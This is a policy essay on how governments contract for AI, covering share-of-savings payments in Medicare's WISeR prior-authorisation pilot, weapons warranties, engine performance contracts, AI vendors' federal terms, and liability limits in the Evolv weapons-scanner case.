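Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $10,000 on average, the discount is 3%, and the vendor has a top quality score. The vendor then earns $2,425 for each denial, which is 25% of the $9,700 left after the discount. Suppose also that each review costs the vendor $100 and responding to an appeal costs another $100. All of these numbers are invented except the 25% rate.

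| Vendor's decision | Fee it keeps | Its costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Correct denial | $2,425 | $100 | +$2,325 |
| Wrongful denial, doctor wins on appeal | $0 | $200 | −$200 |
| Wrongful denial, nobody appeals | $2,425 | $100 | +$2,325 |

The vendor earns the same fee for an unchallenged wrongful denial as for a correct one. When a patient qualifies for the treatment, the vendor loses $100 by approving it, and denying it pays better on average unless doctors overturn more than 96% of such denials. The incentive to deny wrongly is weaker for cheap treatments. For a $400 treatment, the fee is only $97, and wrongful denials stop paying once doctors overturn about half of them.

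Appeals probably catch far fewer than 96%, because a doctor cannot directly appeal a refusal of advance approval. The doctor has to treat the patient, submit a claim, let Medicare deny it and then appeal, which puts a lot of money at risk for a $10,000 procedure. Resubmitting the request is safer but takes staff time, and some practices will give up or choose another treatment.

A vendor can also deny a request for technical errors or insufficient documentation. If the practice never resubmits the request, the vendor appears to earn the full fee, even if the patient needed the treatment.

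The 120-day limit leaves another gap. If the doctor asks again on day 130, the guide treats that as a new request. If the vendor then approves it, the vendor apparently keeps its fee for the first denial even though Medicare pays for the treatment.

The quality multiplier does little to offset this. Suppose a vendor issues 1,000 correct denials in a quarter and has a top score. If it lets its standards slip and its score falls into the lowest band, it loses 10% of its fees, but 112 additional wrongful denials that nobody overturns would more than make up for the loss.

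The requirement that a clinician confirm each denial is a better safeguard, since clinicians have professional duties and could lose their licences. But CMS says the vendors employ these clinicians, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

### The first year

Haste contributed at least as much as greed to the early problems. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and that it had not had time to test the whole process with doctors. CMS kept the January date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which it called "the only path available".

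That was a sensible way to handle untested software. It put the cost of errors on Medicare instead of patients, and Innovaccer would have earned nothing from the approvals. But the formula gave the company a strong reason to finish the part of its system that could issue denials, and much less reason to finish the parts that doctors needed to submit requests and get answers.

CMS wrote to four of the six vendors in the first three months, according to letters released in October (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

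| State | Vendor | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | None in the released letters |
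| Texas | Cohere Health | None in the released letters |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's fees if the company missed its deadlines for a corrective action plan.

Vendors are supposed to answer most requests within three days, but one request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete. In September, the law firm Parker Poe (2026) reported that CMS had required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit.

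Doctors object mostly to the paperwork and to patients' pain. One Ohio practice told CMS that patients were calling its offices "crying in pain" while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous", while federal officials argue that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

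Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Those figures do not show how many denials were wrong. CMS chose treatments with a record of overuse, and some of the denials may have been for missing documents. The share of denials that doctors overturned matters most for the formula, but no complete count appears to be public. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

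There is better evidence that the programme reduces treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six WISeR states with others over the programme's first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted treatments by about 20%, with no significant change in treatments outside the programme. The study's data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger. It is unclear how much of the treatment that patients no longer received was wasteful.

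Virtix has also made it easier for doctors to become exempt from review, which the formula discourages. CMS requires vendors to exempt doctors who have made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved, but lets vendors choose a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) sets it at 80%. In the worked example, a vendor earns $3,850 from a doctor who makes ten requests and has eight approved, and Virtix gives up that money by exempting the doctor. It may have wanted to reduce its backlog or repair its relations with doctors. Either way, vendors' decisions don't depend only on the fee.

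Congress may end WISeR before anyone can settle the question. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would ban funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that kept WISeR running expires on December 11. A vendor that expects to lose the work within weeks has little reason to pay for testing that would take a year to show results.

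### What the fee leaves out

A vendor paid a share of savings earns more when it denies expensive treatments and those denials are not reversed. CMS also requires vendors to educate doctors about the coverage rules and suggest suitable alternatives, but pays nothing extra for doing so. If doctors then stop asking for unnecessary injections, the vendor loses fees even though Medicare saves money.

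The formula also does not subtract the cost of care that a patient needs because a treatment was refused. Someone who is refused an injection, for example, might take stronger painkillers or have surgery. CMS has said it may monitor such outcomes, but a vendor can still earn a quarter of a saving that Medicare never made.

Paying vendors a share of savings also discourages testing. Suppose the vendor denies 1,000 requests for the $10,000 treatment each quarter, 100 of them wrongly, and doctors get ten of those overturned. Thorough software testing would cost the vendor $50,000 and halve the number of wrongful denials. The vendor would lose about $109,000 in fees from denials that nobody would have overturned and save only $500 on appeals. Including the cost of testing, it would be about $159,000 worse off.

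The vendor could profit from the testing if its quality score rose enough. It would still lose about $39,000 if it moved up one band. It would gain about $81,000 if it moved from the lowest band to the highest, but correcting 50 decisions out of 1,000 is unlikely to raise its score that much.

CMS already audits decisions, so it could use a random sample to estimate the total number of wrongful denials and charge the vendor for all of them, including those no one appealed. In the example, testing becomes profitable once the charge exceeds about $3,200 per wrongful denial. If CMS also replaced the share of savings with a flat fee for each review, a charge of about $1,000 would be enough, because the vendor would no longer lose income by approving valid requests. CMS already pays Medicare's regular claims processors in a similar way, by covering the cost of their reviews.

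The audits would have to cover approvals too. Otherwise a vendor on a flat fee could avoid every charge by approving everything, and Medicare would be paying for reviews that save nothing. The auditors would need to be independent and quick, and their judgments would sometimes be wrong, since doctors disagree about who needs a nerve stimulator.

To address delays, CMS could copy Innovaccer's temporary solution and treat any request as approved if the vendor misses the deadline. The vendor would lose its whole fee on a late denial instead of a small percentage, and patients would not have to wait past the deadline. Medicare would also pay for some unnecessary treatment. Dishonest suppliers might flood a struggling vendor with requests, so CMS would probably need to exclude suppliers under investigation.

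### The Pentagon's savings agreement

On September 8, 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and Red Cell Partners, a firm that creates and funds technology companies, announced an OT worth up to $100 million in its first year. Red Cell pays all the upfront costs, and the companies it backs earn money only if they can prove that their AI saved the department money, according to *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026). In Red Cell's hypothetical example, an AI "audit agent" lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts. The company behind the agent would receive a percentage of the savings and could sell the Air Force continuing services.

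The department has less reason to worry about wrongful denials than Medicare does, because poor work by the audit agent harms the Air Force, which can complain. A WISeR vendor's mistakes harm patients who have no contract with it. The department also avoids paying for AI that saves nothing, which is an advantage over an ordinary software licence.

But savings appear sooner than mistakes. Suppose the Air Force cancels a $10 million consulting contract and pays the vendor 25% of the saving, or $2.5 million. A year later, it finds that the software missed $4 million in overpayments that the consultants would have caught. The true saving was $6 million, so the vendor should have received $1.5 million. By then the consultants are gone, and the Air Force may depend on the vendor for the continuing services.

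The public accounts of the agreement do not give the percentage or explain whether a vendor must return money if a saving later disappears. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department would judge the pilot partly on mission outcomes, but that does not mean the vendor's fee would depend on them. The department could hold back half of each fee for two years and deduct the cost of any errors that emerge. In the example, it would be holding $1.25 million when it discovered the overpayments, enough to recover the extra $1 million without going to court.

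## Warranties: the weapons warranty law and performance-based engine contracts

A warranty makes the vendor pay for faults that appear after the buyer has accepted the product. It can also be a sign of quality, because a warranty is expensive for a company that expects its product to fail often. But the vendor pays only if someone notices the fault, files a claim and wins any dispute over it.

In the 1980s, Congress required the Pentagon to get warranties on its weapons. Where auditors could check the figures, the Pentagon got back about five cents for every dollar it spent on the warranties. Airlines seem to have done better by paying an engine maker for each hour their engines flew instead of for each repair. Both cases help show what makes a vendor actually pay for its faults, but they don't show how much a warranty would improve an AI system, because software doesn't wear out as weapons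 and engines do.

### The weapons warranty law

Congress passed the first version of the weapons warranty law in 1984, after years of reports about unreliable and badly made weapons. Defense officials and companies called it unworkable, and Congress soon replaced it with an amended version. The law applied to any weapon that cost more than $100,000 per unit or more than $10 million in total. The main vendor had to promise that the weapon matched the contract's design and manufacturing requirements, had no defects in materials or workmanship at delivery, and met its essential performance requirements.

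The government and the vendor negotiated the warranty terms for each contract. Some warranties made the vendor fix every fault. Others applied only after an agreed number of failures, or only if the government proved that the same defect ran through a whole batch.

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), studied 38 of these contracts. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) estimates that the military was spending about $271 million a year on warranties. The auditors got that figure by multiplying the Pentagon's average yearly contract awards by 0.87%, the average warranty price they had found as a share of a contract's value.

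The five-cent figure comes from the only eight contracts for which the Pentagon could supply both prices and claims. The table also includes a larger Army review.

| Warranties | Price | Value recovered | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter, 1989 and 1990 contracts | $12 million | $402,000 | 3 cents |
| F-16 fighter, 720 aircraft, as of 1991 | $27.86 million | $2.78 million | 10 cents |
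| Multiple Launch Rocket System, 1985 | $1.584 million | $126,000 | 8 cents |
| All eight contracts with full data | $94 million | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Army review of 36 expired missile warranties | $27.9 million | $12.5 million | 45 cents |

The Army's result suggests that five cents may be too low for warranties in general, but even the Army lost more than half of what it paid for them. These prices also exclude what the government spent negotiating and administering the warranties.

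A warranty with a low return may still have worked, because a vendor that responded by building a better weapon would also face few claims. But GAO found no evidence that warranties had made any of the weapons more reliable, and most of the procurement officials it interviewed did not think they had.

Many faults never led to warranty claims. An Air Force mechanic's job was to get the aircraft flying again, but the warranty required someone to set the broken part aside until officials decided whether it was covered. Mechanics also moved parts from one aircraft to another, which could void the warranty. Air Force inspectors estimated that units reported only 15% to 20% of failures on the form that many warranties relied on.

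Vendors also disputed the claims they received. The F-15E office identified 260 possible claims, and the vendor rejected 126, sometimes because the failed part was no longer available to inspect. If the reporting and acceptance rates applied to the same aircraft, the vendor would have paid for only about 8% to 10% of failures. In the worked model, paying for so few would weaken its incentive as much as cutting its liability cap by 90%.

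GAO also argued that warranties gave vendors little incentive to prevent failures because vendors added the expected cost of repairs to the price. That seems too strong, since a vendor that has charged for ten repairs still makes more money if it does only five. The bigger problem was that vendors could avoid paying for most failures.

The auditors were more persuasive about insurance. The federal government can absorb the loss of a weapon, so it has little need to pay someone else to carry that risk. It is also usually the only buyer, so the vendor cannot spread the cost of a warranty over other customers.

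The law let officials waive a warranty that was not worth the money, but a waiver needed approval from an assistant secretary or higher. Only 21 requests had reached that level since 1985. The F-16 office spent 11 months on a request that failed, then failed again in 1994. The warranty it had to obtain promised that the aircraft would be available 85% of the time, although everyone involved knew it had already achieved 91%. GAO called this "a warranty in name only". Requiring every vendor to offer a warranty had also removed most of a warranty's value as a sign of quality.

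GAO recommended repeal, the Pentagon strongly agreed, and Congress repealed the law in the late 1990s.

### Paying for engines by the hour

Under a traditional time-and-materials contract, an airline pays the engine maker for parts and labour at each repair, so the maker earns more when engines break down. Under a performance-based contract, known as "power by the hour", the airline pays a fee for every hour its engines fly, sometimes with a guaranteed minimum. *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) describes this approach and its defence version as replacements for fixed-price and cost-plus support contracts.

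Under a performance-based contract, the maker earns nothing beyond any guaranteed minimum while an engine is in the workshop. Nobody has to keep a broken part or prove whose fault the breakdown was.

*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) examines whether hourly contracts make engines more reliable, using records from a major engine manufacturer. A 2009 draft identifies the company as Rolls-Royce and describes data from July 2002 to July 2007 on 763 engines belonging to 62 customers, with 79% of the engines on hourly contracts. The paper measures reliability as the average number of flying hours between removals, when mechanics take an engine off the aircraft for repair or maintenance.

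Engines on traditional contracts flew an average of about 3,712 hours between removals, compared with 3,369 for engines on hourly contracts. But airlines chose their own contracts, and airlines with large fleets were more likely to choose hourly ones. If airlines that expected more engine trouble also preferred hourly contracts, the averages would hide any improvement those contracts produced.

Guajardo and colleagues therefore modelled the choice of contract and the reliability of the engine together:

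z = 1 if wγ + υ > 0, and 0 otherwise

y = xβ + δz + ε

In the first equation, z is 1 if the engine has an hourly contract, and w contains factors that affect the choice of contract, such as fleet size. In the second, y is the hours between removals, x covers the engine's model and age, and δ is the effect of the hourly contract. Both υ and ε stand for unobserved influences. They can be correlated in the model, so an unobserved reason for choosing an hourly contract can also affect reliability without distorting the estimate of δ.

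With this correction, the published paper finds that reliability was 25% to 40% higher under hourly contracts. An engine that would otherwise fly 3,500 hours between removals would fly another 875 to 1,400 hours. The results are consistent with more frequent scheduled maintenance and with more careful work at each visit. For an AI vendor, both kinds of work would count as safety spending.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The draft had put it at 10% to 25%. Both estimates depend on the model describing airlines' choices correctly. The draft's sample also left out engines that mechanics never removed during the five years, and these probably included some of the most reliable ones.

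The evidence from defence is weaker. The draft cites a 2008 GAO report that found mixed results from the Pentagon's version of these contracts and too little cost data to judge many of them.

### What AI vendors promise the government

Leading AI vendors promise federal agencies less in their terms than weapons contractors did in their warranties. The table compares OpenAI's federal agreement, which GSA approved on April 30, 2026, with a July 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for orders through the GSA schedule.

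| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Main promise** | The service will match its documentation "in all material respects" | Anthropic developed the service, and intends it to operate, in line with its model cards |
| **Security** | OpenAI will follow its published security measures, which it may update | Overall security will not materially decrease |
| **Accuracy** | No promise; the agency must evaluate the output | No promise; the agency must evaluate the output |
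| **Usual limit on damages** | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Fees for the customer's use in the previous 12 months |

GSA removed Anthropic from the schedule in February and restored the earlier arrangement after a court order (GSA, 2026), but later agreements could contain different promises.

A model card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. Anthropic's promise about model cards covers how it built the service and what it intended, so a model that performs badly does not clearly break that promise. Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms contain neither this promise nor the one about security, so federal buyers got something extra. By contrast, OpenAI made the same promise about documentation to ordinary business customers in 2025.

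OpenAI's promise is easier to test, but it depends on documentation that OpenAI writes. If the documentation warns that the model can make mistakes, a wrong answer may be consistent with it. The agreement also does not guarantee "that defects will be corrected".

Both vendors disclaim the implied promises that a product is merchantable and fit for its purpose. The standard federal commercial clause includes those promises, so an agency and a vendor could dispute which document prevails. Anthropic's terms also exclude the cost of buying a substitute, the kind of loss that made up most of Indiana's damages from IBM. Under the $1 deals of 2025, a liability limit based on a year's fees would have been close to zero.

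### Why a defect is hard to define

It is harder to agree that a screening model is faulty than that an engine has stopped. A model that wrongly rejects 2% of eligible applicants may be working as well as expected, so a single wrong rejection doesn't prove a fault.

Vendors also keep changing their models. Carahsoft, which resold Claude to agencies for $1, advertised "continuous updates as new capabilities are released". An agency that wants to make warranty claims therefore has to record which version handled each case, and the contract should require that version to stay available for testing. Otherwise the evidence may disappear, as the F-15E parts did.

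An update can also help some people and hurt others. Suppose it cuts the overall rate of wrongful rejections from 2% to 1% but raises the rate for people with irregular incomes from 3% to 6%. Whether that is a defect depends on what the contract measures. OpenAI's federal terms require the government's consent for any "material reduction in Services" but do not specify whether a less accurate model counts as one.

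The agency's use changes too. If a legislature rewrites the eligibility rules, a model that was accurate in June may be wrong in July even though the vendor changed nothing. OpenAI's warranty applies only when the customer uses the service in line with the agreement, and weapons vendors often blamed faults on how the military had used or repaired their equipment.

### Promises an agency could enforce

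An agency can separate these causes with two tests. It can run the model on a fixed set of past applications, with answers that caseworkers have checked, before acceptance and after every update. It can also have caseworkers recheck a fresh sample of real decisions each quarter. If the score on the fixed set falls, the vendor's update is the likely cause. If that score holds steady while errors in new cases rise, the applicants or the rules have probably changed, and the agency may have to pay for the adjustment.

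A warranty on error rates needs some allowance for chance. Suppose the vendor warrants that its system will wrongly reject no more than 1% of eligible people, and the agency rechecks 1,000 of them. A system with a true error rate of 1% will make about ten errors on average, but sometimes a few more. If the warranty applies only above 20 errors, that system will almost never trigger it, while a system with a true error rate of 3% will trigger it more than 95% of the time. Groups that face a higher risk need their own samples and limits.

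Uptime, the share of time that a service is available, is much easier to measure than accuracy. It matters for a system that staff use all day, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy. Michigan's fraud software could have run without interruption and still been wrong 93% of the time. This is also the main obstacle to copying the engine contracts, because hours of operation are good evidence that an engine worked but not that screening software was accurate.

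Usage-based pricing has the same weakness. The vendor earns as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, and may earn more if staff have to ask again. Although this pricing resembles power by the hour, it is closer to the time-and-materials contracts that gave engine makers little reason to improve.

A promise about repair time could work well alongside the error limit. Repair time would run from when the agency reports a failed test until the model passes again, even if the vendor only restores the previous version. If the vendor lost 10% of a month's fee for each day beyond an agreed five, a 15-day repair would cost it the whole fee. The agency would deduct the money from the next bill, so its staff would not have to file a claim for every wrong decision.

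The European Union's model contract clauses for public purchases of AI offer a starting point. For high-risk systems, the buyer and vendor write the required accuracy levels, and how to measure them, into an annex. But the clauses leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract, so an agency using them still has to decide how much the vendor loses for missing a target.

In the United States, OpenAI's federal agreement allows such promises because the order form takes priority over the general terms. An agency with enough bargaining power could put its error limit, repair deadline and deductions in the order form.

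GAO's point about insurance suggests that an agency should be selective about the warranties it buys. A vendor can spread the cost of a general warranty, such as one for uptime, across thousands of customers, but only one agency needs a warranty covering its own benefit rules, and it will probably pay the full cost. That warranty may still be worth buying, because the government's ability to absorb losses doesn't help an applicant who misses a rent payment. The agency should ask for prices with and without the warranty, which the military often failed to do. In 24 of the 38 contracts GAO examined, the warranty had no separate price, so officials could hardly tell whether it was worth the money.

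## Legal limits on vendor liability: the Evolv weapons detector

A warranty sets out what a vendor owes its customer. The vendor's liability to other people, such as those hurt in an attack that a security scanner should have prevented, depends mostly on law outside the contract. Several federal laws and court rulings can reduce that liability.

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, has one of these protections. Schools, stadiums and hospitals use its Evolv Express scanners to screen visitors for weapons. Sensors detect metal objects, and AI software is meant to distinguish guns and knives from phones and keys. The scanners have missed weapons, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of misleading schools about the scanners. These failures have cost the company little, but mostly for reasons unrelated to its legal protection.

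### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (SAFETY Act) so that fear of lawsuits would not stop companies from selling products that could prevent terrorist attacks or limit the damage, according to Mondaq. Vendors apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for liability protection. The act's criteria include evidence that the technology works or that the government has used it before, an extraordinarily large liability risk, and a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology without protection.

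The vendor must carry the liability insurance that DHS requires, but DHS cannot require more than the vendor can reasonably buy on the world market while keeping the product affordable. In return, the vendor's total liability for a covered attack cannot exceed the required amount of insurance. Courts cannot award punitive damages, and they must reduce a victim's award by any compensation the victim can get elsewhere.

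Suppose DHS requires $20 million of insurance, and an attack causes $100 million of harm for which the vendor would otherwise be liable. The victims can collect at most $20 million from the vendor, which its insurer pays. In the worked model, a vendor with a $20 million cap spent $1.4 million on safety because it would have paid the $20 million itself. The insured vendor pays only the premium and any deductible, so its capped liability gives it a reason to spend on safety only if the insurer charges careless vendors more.

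The Act covers only claims that arise from an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides what counts as one. To qualify, an act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft and ships), and involve weapons or methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition does not include a political motive, so a mass shooting at a stadium might qualify, though a stabbing at a school almost certainly would not.

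DHS offers two levels of protection. Designation, which DHS typically grants for five years, provides the liability cap. Certification adds a presumption that the vendor can use the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court created for suppliers of military equipment. To certify a product, DHS must review its design and decide whether it will work as intended and is safe to use. Anyone suing the vendor can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the vendor told DHS.

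DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists Evolv Express as a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector" with a designation that runs from March 29, 2022, to March 31, 2027. One of the ordinary metal detectors made by Garrett, a competitor, has the stronger certification. In June, Evolv (2026) announced that DHS had also designated its bag scanner.

The designation also has commercial value. Evolv (2022) advertised it as proof that Express had met or exceeded DHS's performance standards, and Evolv's March 2026 annual report lists losing it as a business risk. The company therefore has a reason to keep the scanner good enough to pass the next review, even if the liability cap weakens its other reasons to do so.

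### How the scanners performed

New York City tested the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Police made 2,749 scans, fewer than 100 a day, and 118 of them (4.29%) were false alarms, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns in one-month*. The scans turned up 12 knives and no guns, City & State (2024) reported. If each knife set off one alarm, about one alarm in eleven was for a knife.

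Most of the alarms in the pilot were false, and the Legal Aid Society called it "objectively a failure". The results don't measure how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody knows what the riders who didn't set off an alarm were carrying. To measure that, the police would have had to send testers through with hidden weapons. The police also did not say how many officers the scanners needed.

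In October 2022, a school's scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student, according to the FTC. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Gizmodo describes other errors from the FTC's complaint, including a scanner that missed an off-duty officer's weapon and one that sounded an alarm over a lunchbox.

In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned schools that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. Evolv's annual report attributes some past misses to errors by customers' staff, such as setting the sensitivity wrongly. That may often be true, but it also gives the company an argument against paying for a miss.

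The extra staff can cost more than the scanners. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* describes a district that leases scanners for $280,000 over four years and pays $250,000 a year for people to run them, which would total $1 million over the lease. Evolv had told schools that its scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

In Rockford, Illinois, a district spent over $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. They found five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over laptops, NBC Chicago reported. That is $500,000 for each knife, although the count leaves out any weapons that students left at home because of the scanners. The Utah district also values them as a deterrent, and a school safety director told Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that he had confiscated several guns on his first day with Evolv.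 (Hunterbrook discloses that it may trade on its reporting.)

### The FTC's case

The FTC sued Evolv on November 26, 2024, and settled the case the same day. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and outperform metal detectors. According to EFF, the FTC argued in its complaint that Express detects only metal, so it differed from a metal detector only in how it was marketed. Express also cost about five times as much as a metal detector. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing.

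The court approved the order on December 5. It bans Evolv from making claims about its products' performance without reliable evidence (FTC, *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). This gives the company a direct reason to pay for tests, at least of the features it wants to advertise, though it could also comply by advertising less.

The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. A school qualified if it had signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023, unless it had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after it began using the first ones. The FTC presumably thought the excluded customers had been better able to judge the product. But a school pilot, like the subway one, reveals false alarms much more readily than missed weapons. The 15-scanner limit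 also excluded the biggest buyers, probably including a Kentucky district that spent $17 million.

The schools that qualified to cancel got no refunds. Evolv (2024) estimated that the right to cancel affected 237 scanners, about 4% of the total, which brought in $3.9 million a year, or roughly $16,500 each. A school that rented ten scanners at that price for four years and cancelled halfway through would have saved about $330,000 but not recovered the $330,000 it had already paid.

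Even this remedy was legally doubtful. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported the case but argued in her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2024) that the FTC had no power to rewrite contracts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not obtain refunds under the section of law it was using. Holyoak noted that the schools' contracts gave them no right to cancel, so without the order Evolv could have demanded every unpaid fee from a school that left. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson accepted the remedy in his *Concurring Statement* (2024) but placed it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

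### Who paid for each failure

Investors also sued, alleging that Evolv had misled them about its products and its accounts. Evolv's August 2026 quarterly report describes a $15 million settlement, of which insurers were to pay $14.3 million. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) puts the settlement at about 9% of the investors' estimated maximum damages. A Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry into Evolv's marketing was still open in August.

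| Failure | Who bore most of the cost | Known cost to Evolv |
|---|---|---|
| Missed knife, October 2022 | The injured student | Nothing under the FTC settlement |
| False alarms in schools | Schools, in staff time | None reported |
| Alleged false claims to schools | Schools, in fees already paid | Up to $10.5 million in future revenue |
| Disappointing subway pilot | Police, in staff time, and the riders they stopped | No contract as of October 2024 |
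| Alleged false statements to investors | Shareholders, then insurers | $0.7 million of the settlement |

The SAFETY Act probably did not reduce any of these costs, because none of the failures involved anything like a terrorist attack. Evolv's main protections were its long contracts, its insurance and the FTC's limited powers. Its terms of sale also limit its liability, though the company warns that courts may not always enforce those limits.

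### Vendors that follow the government's specifications

The government contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash at sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

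1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

An AI vendor would often fail the first condition. An agency that buys a commercial language model approves only a general description of the product, and the vendor chooses the training data and methods that shape its behaviour. If the model wrongly rejects benefit applicants with irregular incomes, the vendor can hardly argue that the agency specified that result.

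The defense becomes more plausible when the agency dictates the feature that causes the harm, such as the score below which the software must reject an applicant. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected in its Pentagon agreement, is probably too vague to count as a precise specification. A list of requests that the model must never refuse might be precise enough. The vendor would still have to show that the model matched the specification when it caused the harm, which could be difficult after several updates.

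The Court added the third condition because the defense would otherwise reward suppliers for hiding risks. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. Like GSA's duty to report changes, it therefore works best when the contract also specifies the tests.

The government contractor defense is based on federal interests, so it offers little protection to companies that sell to states, such as the vendors sued in Michigan. Lower courts also disagree about whether it covers non-military products. For terrorism claims, SAFETY Act certification avoids both problems by creating a presumption that the defense applies, even when the customer is a school. Evolv's SAFETY Act designation does not include this presumption.

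A vendor that the defense does not protect might ask the government to cover what the vendor owes victims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, tried this after settling with veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses. The government had ordered the companies under the Defense Production Act to produce it to government specifications, but the Supreme Court held that this did not imply a promise to reimburse them.

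An AI vendor that designed its model's behaviour itself would have an even weaker claim. Under the ruling, a vendor that the government orders to remove a safeguard should not expect reimbursement unless the contract explicitly promises it. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to give Anthropic such an order under the same Act.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is an exception to the usual ban on open-ended federal indemnities. It lets authorised agencies with national defence functions cover risks that a contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The standard clause applies to losses that insurance does not cover.

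The parties can define the risk of a rocket fuel explosion much more easily than the risks of a model whose behaviour nobody fully specified. If the government indemnified the vendor for "any harmful output", it would pay for faults that only the vendor could have prevented, and the vendor would have little financial reason to look for them. A narrower indemnity could cover one dangerous use, such as controlling equipment that handles explosives, if the vendor passes agreed tests. A school district could not offer even that, because the law gives this power only to federal agencies.

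### Do liability caps help or harm safety?

The best argument for a cap is that a terrorist attack could cause losses far beyond what a company owns or can insure. Evolv lost $33.1 million in 2025 and might be unable to pay a $100 million judgment. For a company like that, the SAFETY Act's insurance requirement could leave victims with more money than unlimited liability would. DHS also reviews a product before granting protection, so the vendor has to provide some evidence that the product works. DHS says it treats applications without enough information as incomplete.

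It is less clear that caps bring vendors into the market. Federal Bar Association (2008) reports that the government struggled in the Act's early years to get private companies to take part. Many have since joined, including the Houston Astros baseball team for its stadium security. But Evolv began selling Express in October 2019, more than two years before the 2022 designation, so it evidently did not need the designation to enter the market.

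The argument against liability caps is that a vendor has less reason to improve a product once it has passed the review. Akey and Appel's pollution study supports this indirectly, but Evolv's record is inconclusive. The scanner missed the knife about seven months after its DHS designation, but DHS had reviewed it as a defence against terrorism, and a scanner that detects rifles and bombs may still miss a knife in a school bag.

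A better test would compare how products performed before and after approval, and how much their vendors spent on testing. Outsiders would struggle to do this because DHS's *6 C.F.R. Part 25* treats liability estimates and insurance quotations as confidential. When Evolv's designation comes up for renewal in March 2027, DHS could collect some of the evidence itself by asking for results from tests with hidden weapons at the sensitivity settings schools use.

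## What vendors disclose: fact sheets, false-claims penalties and refunds

Most governments that buy AI rely largely on what the vendor tells them, as the schools that bought Evolv's scanners did. A vendor's honesty may depend on what a false or missing answer would cost it. A vendor usually loses nothing by giving a city vague answers on a fact sheet, but one that lies to the federal government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte repaid about a fifth of its fee for a government report after an academic noticed that some of its sources did not exist.

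These cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the penalty's effect, but they show what vendors leave out and how buyers discover the omissions.

### Fact sheets with little or no penalty

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, publishes a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors about their system's purpose, training data, tests and performance. Vendors have to fill one out to join the coalition, but its reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete and leave each government to judge their quality.

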